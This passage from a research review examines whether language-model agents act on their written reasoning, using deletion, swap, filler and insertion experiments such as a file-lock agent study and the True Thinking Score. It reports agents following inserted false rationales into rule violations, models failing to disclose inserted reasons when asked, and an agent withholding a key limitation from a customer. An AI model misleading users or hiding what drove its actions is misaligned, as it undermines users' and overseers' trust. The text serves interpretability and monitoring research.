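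Filler doesn't make the computation equal, though, because dots supplied by a researcher add tokens to process but can't carry intermediate results forward as the model's own writing can.

### The file-lock study

Mouseli and Moayedi ran all four tests on one task, so the results are easy to compare. Their agent manages three log files and a report in a small simulated file system. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn, for at most eight turns.

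The first message lists whether each file is locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file. The job reports which file it flipped, but not the new setting. If `beta.log` starts out locked and the job flips it once, the file is now unlocked, although no message states this. The agent can always work out which files are locked from its context, or it can use a turn to check one file.

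The main outcome is the violation rate V, the share of the agent's attempts to move or delete an unarchived file that target a locked one. Two differences in V separate the effect of writing reasoning now from the effect of keeping old reasoning:

Δ_gen = V(no reasoning) − V(reasoning each turn, none kept)

Δ_ret = V(reasoning each turn, none kept) − V(reasoning each turn, all kept)

Commands and their results stay in the context throughout, so deleting the reasoning never deletes the evidence about the locks.

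| | No reasoning | Reasoning, none kept | Reasoning, all kept | Δ_gen | Δ_ret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | 22.8% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 20.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 turns | 28.5% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 24.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | 15.2% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 10.4 | 1.4 |

In the eight-turn runs, nearly all of Qwen3-8B's improvement came from reasoning at the moment of action (the generation effect). The confidence interval for its retention effect includes zero, and at 95% confidence that effect is at most 7.6% as large as the generation effect. For Qwen3.5-9B the upper limit is 44%, so the difference between the two effects is much less certain.

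Retaining reasoning mattered more when the agent had more to keep track of. In sixteen-turn episodes with seven flips, it cut violations by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.1) and raised task success from 67% to 75%. The claim in the paper's title, *Computation, Not Memory*, therefore fits the short episodes better than the long ones.

In the retention comparison, Qwen3-8B also wrote less new reasoning when its earlier reasoning stayed in context, about 3,600 characters per turn compared with about 8,300 without it. The agent may have reused earlier reasoning instead of writing new reasoning, which would leave the violation rate about the same even though it was using what it had written before.

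### Notes that survive deletion, and notes that go stale

To test the effect of old reasoning on its own, Mouseli and Moayedi made the agent act on 400 saved decisions per model without new reasoning. Keeping all its earlier replies, including their reasoning, cut violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Old reasoning can therefore partly replace new reasoning. The agents also became more cautious. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves of log files under these conditions, compared with 67 with new reasoning and no notes.

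Most of the benefit came from short notes outside the reasoning blocks, where the agents usually repeated some of their thinking just before the command. With those notes still in place, deleting the blocks changed the violation count by only 0.25 per 100 decisions. From that result alone, a researcher could have wrongly concluded that the agents made no use of their earlier thinking, even though the useful part was still in the context. Before interpreting a null result from deletion, researchers should check whether the remaining context contains the same conclusions as the deleted reasoning.

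Notes can also mislead a model once the facts change. The researchers found 75 decisions per model where an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, then added an announcement that the background job had locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of the 75 cases when it had its notes, and in 10 when it didn't. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21.

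All 21 of those errors involved a file that the job had also flipped earlier, so the agent may have confused the new announcement with the old one. When the researchers numbered the announcements in a new comparison, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 out of 75. The numbering had no clear effect on the agent that didn't reason, which suggests that fresh reasoning helps partly by putting events in order.

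### When the format hides the reasoning

A side experiment in the study shows how easily a block-level test can mislead. Mouseli and Moayedi also ran the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has no chat-assistant training, using a plain-text transcript instead of a chat format. Its violation rate was 32.6% without reasoning, 32.4% with reasoning written but not kept, and 18.9% with all reasoning kept. Taken at face value, these results reverse the main finding, because writing reasoning barely changed the violation rate and keeping it lowered the rate substantially.

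But when its history showed only bare commands, the base model copied the pattern and mostly stopped reasoning, with fewer than 20 characters of reasoning in 82% of its turns. That share fell to 16% when the old reasoning was kept, because the model had examples to imitate. The chat-trained Qwen3-8B did the same in the plain-text format, so the format was probably the cause. The "retention" effect came largely from whether the agent reasoned at all. Experiments that delete old blocks therefore need to measure how much new reasoning the agent still writes.

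### Filler, borrowed reasoning and a correct answer

In live runs, agents with different reasoning soon face different files and locks. To compare them at the same point, Mouseli and Moayedi saved 400 prompts per model from runs in which the agent had reasoned. They then supplied different text before the next command. The table gives violations as a share of attempts, with the counts.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
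|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% (21 of 43) | 40.4% (21 of 52) |
| Dots, equal in length to the model's own reasoning | 46.6% (27 of 58) | 39.6% (21 of 53) |
| The model's reasoning from another episode | 82.1% (23 of 28) | 40.0% (10 of 25) |
| A correct table of locks and locations | 31.7% (32 of 101) | 15.6% (20 of 128) |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% (3 of 52) | 4.3% (2 of 46) |

The dots made almost no difference, so extra tokens alone weren't what the agent lacked. However, neither model had learned to use dots, and the filler for Qwen3-8B had a median length of about 1,700 tokens, which is unusual in a prompt. A model trained to compute over filler might do better.

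Reasoning from another episode is a stronger control because it is fluent, on topic and in the model's own style. It didn't lower the violation rate for either model. Qwen3-8B's rate was 82.1%, but the agent made only 28 attempts and committed about as many violations as it did with no reasoning. The borrowed text mainly reduced the number of legitimate moves it made.

The most informative control is the correct table, which contained the answer the agent was supposed to work out by reasoning. The agent still broke the rule far more often with the table than with its own reasoning. Qwen3-8B checked a file's lock only 18 times with the table, compared with 155 times with no reasoning, and it often moved files that the table listed as locked.

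The agent therefore had to connect the locks to the rule, not just know them, and it seems to have done so through its own reasoning. In the live runs, Qwen3-8B without reasoning broke the rule in 12.8% of attempts on files whose lock had not changed since the first message. With reasoning, it did so in at most 0.4%. Still, a table in place of reasoning is an unfamiliar format, and a reminder of the rule beside it might have narrowed the gap.

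### Swapping reasoning between two histories

Reasoning from another episode differs from the original in many ways. To limit these differences, Mouseli and Moayedi made two copies of a prompt that differed only in whether one log file started out locked. Nothing later in the history affected or mentioned the lock. The model reasoned separately about each copy, and the researchers tested every combination of history and reasoning. The table shows in how many of the 114 pairs Qwen3-8B moved the file.

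| | Reasoning written for the locked copy | Reasoning written for the unlocked copy |
|---|---|---|
| File is locked | 0 | 43 |
| File is unlocked | At most 2 | 45 |

The agent followed the reasoning almost completely. When given reasoning written for the unlocked copy, it broke the rule in 43 pairs, even though it had been told in its own context that the file was locked. Changing whether the file was locked, while keeping the reasoning the same, changed the decision in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way, moving the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs. The results with borrowed moves in Okcu and colleagues' grid world support the same conclusion, but here the two histories differed by a single fact.

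Next, the researchers left each model's own reasoning in place and reversed only the phrases that stated the file's lock, such as "`beta.log` is locked". This changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair, although it did shift the model's answer when the researchers asked about the lock directly. In the locked copies, the edit also made the move more probable, but rarely by enough to change the agent's choice. For Qwen3-8B, the increase in log-probability was about 28% of the increase from the full swap.

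One edited trace helps explain the gap. It listed `alpha.log` as unlocked but kept the words "don't touch" and the conclusion that only the report was unlocked. The agent left `alpha.log` alone. The researchers' rule also missed statements that used a pronoun or covered several files together, so some traces still contained the original fact. The agent seems to have followed the plan at the end of the reasoning, which the edit didn't change. Editing a finished trace can't show whether the lock statement shaped that plan as the model wrote it.

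In the hardest version of the swap, the background job had flipped each file's lock once, so the agent had to work out the current setting. The table shows the number of pairs in which the agent moved the file, out of 122 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B, file now locked | Qwen3-8B, file now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now unlocked |
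|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the other copy | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B acted on the outdated lock status, moving the file more often when it was locked than when it was unlocked. The model's own reasoning corrected this error, but the error returned when that reasoning was swapped.

Swapping reasoning changed Qwen3.5-9B's actions little, although withholding it changed them a great deal. The model moved the locked file 98 times without its reasoning and 7 times with it, but even with its reasoning it rarely moved the unlocked file. The two blocks of reasoning in each pair mostly led to the same kind of action, so swapping them could change little. The model did follow swapped reasoning when no flip was involved, moving the locked file in 155 of 303 pairs. A null result from a swap therefore means little unless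 the two blocks lead to different actions in their own histories.

These swaps tested one command at a time, and the agent had to act immediately after reading the transplanted text. In a live run, it might detect the conflict on the next turn. Both models come from the same developer and have fewer than ten billion parameters each.

### Deleting earlier reasoning from other agents

Keeping earlier reasoning in context can matter more than it did in the short file-lock episodes, where it had little effect. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI developer, tested its M2 model with and without the model's earlier reasoning in context. Deleting the reasoning lowered the score from 87 to 64 on Tau², a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and from 44.0 to 31.4 on BrowseComp, which requires long web searches. On SWE-bench Verified, the score fell only from 69.4 to 67.2.

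MiniMax built M2 to carry its reasoning forward, so deleting earlier reasoning gave the model an unfamiliar kind of prompt as well as removing the information in it. The company was also urging developers to send the reasoning back to the model. A later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes particularly large gains in deep search and software engineering when the reasoning is kept. MiniMax's earlier figures also show a large gain for search, but the gain for software engineering was the smallest across the five benchmarks it listed.

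Keeping earlier reasoning also helps some models that delete it by default, so an unfamiliar format can't explain every benefit of retention. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports gains of about 2–5% for Qwen3 reasoning models on multi-turn tool-calling tasks when they kept their earlier reasoning. But retention can hurt in conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of open-ended dialogue, and keeping its reasoning lowered the average outcome in three of them.

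These studies mostly measure final scores, so they can't tell us which earlier blocks mattered or how long they went on mattering.

### How far one block carries

An agent may reason once, form a plan and follow it for several turns. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, measured how long this support lasts. They took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B in a simulated science lab and an online shop, chose a cutoff turn, and deleted all reasoning after it. The original actions and observations stayed in place. At each later turn j, they generated K = 4 actions without new reasoning and calculated the recovery rate:

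Rec_j = (1/K) Σ_k 1[â_j^(k) ≃ a_j*]

Here a_j* is the action the agent originally took, â_j^(k) is the k-th new action, and ≃ means the two count as the same. The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If three of the four new actions match, the recovery rate is 75%. Some blocks supported only the next action, and others supported actions several turns later.

Four samples give a coarse estimate, and the recovery rate also needs a noise floor.

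Generating actions at every turn is expensive, so Cheng and colleagues looked for a cheaper signal. They calculated how much the deletion lowered the model's probability of writing the original action:

d_j = ℓ(a_j* | x_j, r_j) − ℓ(a_j* | x̃_j)

The function ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the action, x_j is the full context, r_j is the reasoning at that turn, and x̃_j is the shortened context. The model only has to score existing text, not generate any. Recovery rates were generally high for small drops and lower for larger ones.

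They used this test to find which blocks an agent could do without:

1. Record ℓ for every action in the original run, and always keep the first reasoning block.
2. Starting at turn 2, delete one block and recalculate ℓ for that turn's action and every later one.
3. Make the deletion permanent if no action's ℓ falls by more than 0.001. Otherwise, restore the block.
4. Move to the next turn, with all accepted deletions still in place.

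The threshold is strict. A drop of 0.001 in average log-probability per token is roughly a fall in the typical probability per token from 0.950 to 0.949. But the procedure compares each deletion with the run left after earlier deletions, so small drops can add up. After 29 accepted deletions, the average log-probability per token could have fallen by as much as 0.029, which would nearly halve the probability of a 20-token action.

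Testing the blocks in order helps when the agent has written the same plan twice, say at turns 3 and 7. After removing the copy at turn 3, the procedure tests the copy at turn 7 with no duplicate left. A different order might keep different copies, so the surviving blocks are only one possible set.

Cheng and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to skip the removable blocks. They first fine-tuned it on successful runs with those blocks deleted. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded task success and trained the model to end its reasoning immediately at turns where the procedure had found reasoning unnecessary. The table compares this agent with one trained with standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

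| Benchmark | Success, standard | Success, trained to skip | Cut in reasoning tokens | Turns with no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (science lab) | 74.6% | 73.3% | 32.3% | 70% |
| WebShop (online shop) | 52.0% | 53.4% | 80.2% | 56% |
| AppWorld (phone and email apps) | 65.3% | 65.1% | 46.4% | 52% |
| DeepSearch (search questions) | 35.8% | 35.0% | 62.0% | 6% |

Success stayed within 1.4 percentage points on all four. In one lab task, the agent had to make violet paint. It reasoned about which colors to mix and tried to pick up the red paint, but the simulator replied that the agent couldn't pick up a liquid. The agent reasoned again and decided to pour the red paint into a glass cup. It then poured the blue paint, mixed the two and finished the task without writing any more reasoning. The agent used reasoning to make a plan and to repair it, which matches the idea that one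 block of reasoning can support several later turns.

On search, the agent skipped reasoning on only 6% of turns, so most of the saving must have come from shorter blocks rather than from leaving out whole blocks.

Training also changed the agent. Even if a trained agent succeeds without a block, the original agent may have needed it, because the new weights may now supply what the agent previously got from the text. The deletion test on the original runs is more direct evidence of whether the agent needed the block, but those runs were successful and their actions stayed in the history. Once the history shows red paint in the glass cup, the next step is easy to guess, even if the agent needed its reasoning to get that far.

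### What a fixed history leaves out

A fixed history also prevents a changed action from affecting later turns. If deleting reasoning makes the agent run a different command at turn 4, a fixed-history test restores the original command and its result before testing turn 5. The effect then looks isolated, though in a live run it could have changed the rest of the task.

In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash's context while it worked as an agent. After each turn, they permanently removed about 80% of the new reasoning paragraphs, choosing those most predictable to a second model. The agent's average reward over 260 tasks rose from 0.699 to 0.718.

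That average combines a rise in reward of 0.229 on the 60 security tasks with a fall of about 0.044 on the other 200. The gain on security tasks probably has little to do with which paragraphs the software deleted. In a smaller comparison on 80 tasks, deleting a random 5% of reasoning tokens raised the security score by 0.200, and deleting all the reasoning raised it by 0.232. Because these gains are so similar, a baseline run that scored low by chance or a change in format is a more likely explanation than the lost content.

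The amount of text removed also poorly predicted how much the agent later processed. Deleting a random 10% of reasoning tokens cut total input by 60.5%, while deleting 20% cut it by 44.0%. Wang and colleagues call this "trajectory amplification", meaning that a small deletion changes the agent's next steps and so alters the length of the whole run. The mechanism is plausible, and a fixed-history test could not detect it. But the length of a single run varies by chance, so the gap between the 10% and 20% figures may be noise.

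The researchers' controlled tests on saved states fit the file-lock findings better. Keeping only the most recent block of reasoning preserved a rule-based score of 0.872. Deleting only that block lowered the score to 0.760, and deleting all reasoning lowered it to 0.675. Once the agent had written the relevant code to a file, clearing the reasoning made no difference. In another test, the researchers hid an error message that the agent had already seen, and the agent ran another command and got the same error.

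A block of reasoning matters most while it is the only place a conclusion is recorded. In the running example, a note that the bug is in the parser would matter a lot before the agent edits it, and probably much less once the fix and a passing test are in the context.

### Reasoning that makes an agent worse

In withholding tests, reasoning usually helps, but the benefit depends on what the agent is doing. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model plans the work and sends pieces of it to helpers that search the web, run code or read files. Letting the planner reason raised accuracy on GAIA, a set of tool-use tasks, from 12.7% to 23.0%. Letting only the helpers reason raised it to 15.8%, but slightly lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions. The planner's reasoning also cut the average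 number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1, so it changed the system's actions as well as its accuracy.

Requiring agents to reason can make them perform worse on tasks that involve users. *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handled shop returns, changed airline bookings or acted as phone assistants. In one version, the agent had to call a "think" function before every reply or tool call, which lowered the score in 17 of 18 comparisons across six models and three sets of tasks. GPT-5's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 50% to 42%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 58% to 20%.

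Many of the drops were small. GPT-5's loss on the airline tasks, for example, was only about four tasks out of 50. But the direction was consistent, and the forced thoughts clearly changed what at least some agents did, so a redirect can lead an agent away from a good outcome.

Li and colleagues suggest that thinking made the agents share less with users. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 1.24 long replies per task without thinking and 0.40 with it. The researchers also split replies into separate statements and found that nearly all the models gave users less information when they had to think first.

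In one shop task, a customer wanted to return several items and cancel a garden hose, but only if the shop could cancel the hose separately. The shop couldn't, because the hose was part of a larger order. The agent without the thinking function explained this, and the customer kept the order. The agent with the function planned its next steps, then asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the problem. The customer agreed, and the task failed. The researchers chose this case from tasks where only the thinking agent had failed, so it illustrates their explanation but doesn't show how common the problem is.

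Shorter replies can't explain the largest loss, which was Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the airline tasks. Its success rate there dropped sharply, but its number of long replies per task fell only from 0.42 to 0.34, a difference that could be chance. The model may have had trouble using the required function. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also reasoning models, so the experiment may have given them a second round of thinking rather than turning thinking on. Part of the harm could come from an awkward format.

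The researchers also told agents to share more information, and average success on the shop and airline tasks rose by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points for three models. The result suggests that openness helps agents in general, but it doesn't show that lost openness caused the damage, because these agents didn't have the "think" function. A better test would leave the agent's thought in place, add the missing warning to its reply, and check whether the customer then made the right choice.

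## Deleting, altering and inserting single sentences

In the file-lock study, the agent's action followed whichever block of reasoning the researchers supplied. Swapping whole blocks can't show which sentence the agent acted on, so researchers also edit one sentence or paragraph and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose the coding agent has written "the bug is in the parser" halfway through its reasoning. A researcher could delete the sentence, change "parser" to "lexer", or insert a new claim after it, such as "I already tested the parser and it works".

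Deleting a sentence tests whether the agent needs it, given everything else in its context. Altering the fact in a sentence tests whether the agent relies on that fact. Inserting a sentence tests whether new text can steer the agent, but not whether the agent's own text does.

The researcher also has to decide what to do with the reasoning that comes after the edit. Keeping it can hide the edit's effect, as when the file-lock agents seemed to follow an unedited plan at the end of their reasoning. Cutting it and forcing an immediate action avoids this problem but gives the agent no chance to notice a mistake. Cutting it and letting the agent continue reasoning is closest to normal work, but the new text also varies by chance, so the test needs a noise floor.

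### Three responses to a false sentence

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, let the model write on. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps and corrupted one step, either by changing a number or operation or by adding something false, such as a confident statement of the wrong answer. They then deleted everything after that step, had the model continue, and sorted the continuations into three classes:

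- The model *ignores* the change if it continues as before and never mentions it.
- It *corrects* the change if it points out the error and recovers.
- It *carries the change forward* if it follows the false step to a wrong answer.

The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, over 21,238 continuations.

| Questions | Accuracy before editing | Ignored | Corrected | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
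| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model carried more errors forward on harder questions. Only the math problems had altered numbers, so Jia and Mu also compared the same edits across question sets. The model carried each of their five text edits forward 12 to 24 percentage points more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU. Within MMLU, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. The pattern also held for a Llama model but was weaker for a DeepSeek model trained to reason, which carried fewer errors forward overall.

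To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the type of edit, they added text edits on GSM8K and number edits on arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The text edits carried forward 6.5% of the time and the number edits 64.5%. They attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit. This probably understates the effect of the type of edit, because text edits on the same arithmetic problems carried forward at most 24.2% of the time, although that figure comes from a separate experiment.

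Some of the difficulty effect may also be noise, since models get hard questions wrong more often even when their reasoning is unedited. A simple rule classed one group of BIG-Bench Hard continuations as carrying the edit forward, but human annotators judged that the model had ignored the edit in 40% of them. Continuing from the unedited reasoning would show how often the model gets the answer wrong without an edit.

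The distinction between ignoring and correcting is much less reliable. A language model judge assigned these labels, and Jia and Mu tried four versions of its instructions. Among continuations that hadn't carried the error forward, the share labeled "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across those versions. Two people who labeled 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them, but their consensus matched the judge's labels only 76.0% of the time. In most mismatches, the judge labeled the continuation as correcting the change and the people labeled it as ignoring the change.

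### Why a correction does not make the text decorative

A model that ignores an error and one that corrects it both give the same final answer, so a test based only on the answer can't distinguish them. Jia and Mu argue that if the model recovers the correct answer, the written reasoning did not causally determine it. That may be true of the corrupted step, but it doesn't follow that the reasoning as a whole had no effect.

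Suppose the coding agent reads the corrupted sentence "the bug is in the lexer", writes "no, the error message names the parser", and opens the parser. The agent must have processed the false sentence, because it objected to it. The objection may also have kept it from opening the lexer. An agent's correction can also affect its work, for example by prompting an extra command to check the error message.

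Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, show why corrections are hard to interpret. They had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers one digit at a time, corrupted one intermediate number, and let the model continue. In a hand-labeled sample of 60 continuations, the model explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% and carried it through to the final answer in 3.3%. In another 13.3%, it reasoned with the wrong number but still gave the correct sum. In the other 10.0%, it added a strange extra step that compensated for the error. For instance, after the researchers changed a 100 to a 500, the model subtracted 325.

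Those last two responses are good evidence that the model had another way of getting the answer. Corrections such as "Wait, 112 + 100 = 212" fit two accounts. The model may have been using its written work, and fixed the step after checking it and seeing that 112 + 100 is not 812. Or it may already have worked out the final sum internally and noticed that the corrupted step wouldn't lead there.

### The True Thinking Score

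A deletion test can miss a sentence's effect when earlier text contains the same information. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier reasoning intact and once with errors in it. Their True Thinking Score (TTS) is the average of the two effects:

TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y\* | C, s) − P(y\* | C, s′)| + |P(y\* | C′, s) − P(y\* | C′, s′)| )

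Here y\* is the answer the model gives after its full reasoning, s is the step, and C is everything before it. The researchers make the altered versions, s′ and C′, by shifting the numbers by up to 3 in either direction. If the step has no numbers, they delete it. They cut off the reasoning right after the step, append "The final result is", and measure the probability the model assigns to y\*.

Here is a constructed example.

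| | Original step | Altered step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reasoning intact | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Earlier reasoning altered | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The score is ½ (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26. A test that kept the earlier reasoning intact would have measured an effect of only 0.02, even though the step can support the answer when the earlier reasoning fails.

In a real case from the paper, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked its result. Altering the check changed the probability of the answer by 6.4 × 10⁻¹² with the earlier reasoning intact and by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ with the earlier reasoning also altered. This gives a score of about 3.2 × 10⁻¹², so the check had essentially no effect on the immediate answer. The second figure is less informative than it looks because the earlier reasoning already ended in "cot x" and the method alters only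 numbers there, so the answer was probably still in the context.

The newest version of the paper covers eleven models, with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Zhao and colleagues treat a score of 0.005 or less as a sign that a step is decorative. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored this low, as did about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. On AIME, a harder competition, only 2.3% of steps from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored above 0.7.

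Zhao and colleagues found that Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH after they deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps. If many of those steps had scored low only because they duplicated one another, deleting them together should have lowered accuracy sharply. Deleting the highest-scoring steps did lower accuracy quickly. They also trained Nemotron3-Nano on reasoning with the low-scoring steps removed, which left its accuracy on MATH at 88% and shortened its reasoning from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper calls this a 66% cut, but these figures give a cut of one third.

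They also looked for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the score. They subtracted the average activations of low-scoring steps from those of high-scoring steps and added the difference to corrupted steps that the model had ignored. At the most effective layer, this turned correct answers wrong in 14% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 2% to 22% for a random direction. They also subtracted the difference from corrupted steps that had misled the model, to make it ignore them. This restored the correct answer in 35% to 91% of cases, 6 to 39 percentage points more often than with a random direction.

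For agents, the main weakness of the score is that it measures the answer immediately after the step. A sentence such as "let me check the lexer too" may barely change what the agent would do if interrupted there, yet redirect the next ten sentences.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses simpler tests on 16 frontier models. It removes one sentence at a time to see whether the answer changes (necessity), presents each sentence alone to see whether it is enough to produce the answer (sufficiency), and shuffles the sentences. On movie-review sentiment and grade-school math, general-purpose models had necessity rates below 18%. The paper also computes a combined score, which is necessity multiplied by one minus sufficiency. In one example, GPT-5.4 gave five reasons why a review was negative. Removing any one of them left the answer unchanged, and any one alone was enough to produce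 it, so the score is 0 × (1 − 1) = 0. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote nine steps about the same review, with 44% necessity and 67% sufficiency, for a score of about 0.15.

A sentence that can support the answer on its own raises the TTS but lowers this score. The TTS seems better suited to finding influence, because if five sentences all point to "negative", each could be sufficient and none necessary, even if the model used all five.

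### What happens to an agent's actions

All the results so far concern final answers, mostly to questions with one correct answer. They don't show whether an agent would take a different action. There is less evidence on actions, and much of it comes from editing whole paragraphs or rationales.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models playing four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board, where a player can put a piece in any empty cell. For three models, they had Claude Opus 4.7 label each paragraph of reasoning by its role, such as describing the board, analyzing a particular move or announcing the decision. They then deleted certain paragraphs and made the model choose a move without further reasoning.

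| Paragraphs deleted | Moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Closing decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Closing decision and analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Closing decision and longest analysis of another move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |

Deleting the closing paragraphs made almost no difference while the analysis was still there. Deleting the analysis as well changed up to 60.2% of moves, and the third row shows that deleting just any large piece of text did not have this effect. Chen and colleagues removed the closing decision in every condition because the model could otherwise have repeated it. Leaving it in might have made it seem that the analysis didn't affect the moves either.

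Deleting the analysis also removed paragraphs that compared the chosen move with others, so the edited reasoning may no longer have included that move as a candidate. The result shows that the models often needed the move to appear as a candidate, but not how much they relied on the arguments for it.

Chen and colleagues then restored only the paragraphs that mentioned the model's own next move and nothing further ahead. This reduced the share of changed moves to between 2.5% and 4.5%. They conclude that models write out long sequences of future moves but don't act on them. The deletions alone can't establish this, because a restored remark that a cell "looks strong" may itself be the result of looking ahead. A separate statistical analysis makes their conclusion more plausible. They predicted each move from the reasoning, with and without the positions further ahead. When the two predictions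 disagreed, the one that ignored those positions was correct on 1,236 turns, and the one that used them was correct on 512.

Inserted reasoning can steer an agent even when the agent's own reasoning seems to help it little. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B choose between two possible next actions 400 times in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. They compared its normal choices with those it made without reasoning and those it made after they inserted a plausible but wrong rationale as if the model had written it. They repeated the test after training the model to pick an expert's action over an alternative.

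| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Accuracy without reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Accuracy with the wrong rationale | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Followed the wrong rationale | 81.75% | 28.25% |

Before training, withholding the model's reasoning made almost no difference to its accuracy, but it followed the wrong rationale 81.75% of the time. Some of those cases weren't redirects, because the model was already missing the expert's action more than half the time. The fall to 28.25% after training also makes the model look more resistant than it was, because the trained model started from a much higher accuracy. The wrong rationale lowered accuracy by 42.75 percentage points before training and still lowered it by 35.75 points afterward.

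These were single choices between two listed actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have noticed the mistake on the next turn.

The content of the reasoning barely seemed to matter for the robot-control model DeepThinkVLA. As noted earlier, inverting the stated action changed the gripper command in 18.8% of edited segments. *When Reasoning Helps Action* reports similar rates for gibberish (22.2%), no reasoning (18.6%) and correct reasoning (19.1%). The robot also acted on its first changed command, so later commands may have differed partly because the arm had moved to a different position. The robot succeeded on 86% of 100 tasks with the original reasoning and 91% with either the inverted action or no reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance.

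A driving model in the same paper responded more sensibly. In one scene, it was turning left and faced a yellow arrow, but it planned to continue through the intersection because the light for going straight was green. When the researchers substituted reasoning that identified the arrow and called for a stop, the car slowed down. Steering the model's reasoning toward more accurate statements as it wrote also reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7% on 300 difficult driving clips. Researchers therefore have to test each model separately to see how closely its actions follow the text.

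*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* (2025) proposes holding the evidence fixed and comparing whether it supports the agent's final answer with the original reasoning, with edited reasoning and with none. Fixing the evidence makes the comparison cleaner, but it also prevents the agent from calling a different tool and finding different evidence, which is a likely effect of editing its reasoning.

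### Asking the model about the edit

Asking a model why it acted as it did would take much less work than running these experiments. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether a model's explanation could be trusted. They asked three models for lists that almost always included one particular item, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted, at the start of the model's reasoning, a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were plausible, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name, while others were extreme, such as hatred of humans.

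Without the insertion, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists. With a plausible reason inserted, it appeared in 43.6% of DeepSeek-R1's lists, 13.9% of Qwen3-8B's and 7.1% of Qwen3-235B's. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models rarely mentioned extreme inserted reasons (1.0% of the time for Qwen3-8B, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 17.9% for Qwen3-235B). They gave other explanations, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Qwen3-235B mentioned plausible inserted reasons more often, 70.9% of the time.

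The paper appears to count follow-up questions for every list, including lists that still contained the item and so had no omission to explain. The true disclosure rates may therefore be somewhat higher. This is unlikely to change the result for Qwen3-8B, which left the item out of more than 85% of its lists and still almost never mentioned an extreme reason. The test concerns answers rather than agent actions, but its result is a good reason not to use a model's own explanation to check whether an edit had an effect.

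### Redundant sentences

When two sentences support the same action, deleting either one may not change what the agent does. For example, if a coding agent writes "the stack trace ends in the parser" and later "so the parser is at fault", it may still act on the parser after either sentence is deleted, because the other remains.

| Sentences kept | Probability of opening the parser |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
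| First only | 0.93 |
| Second only | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.40 |

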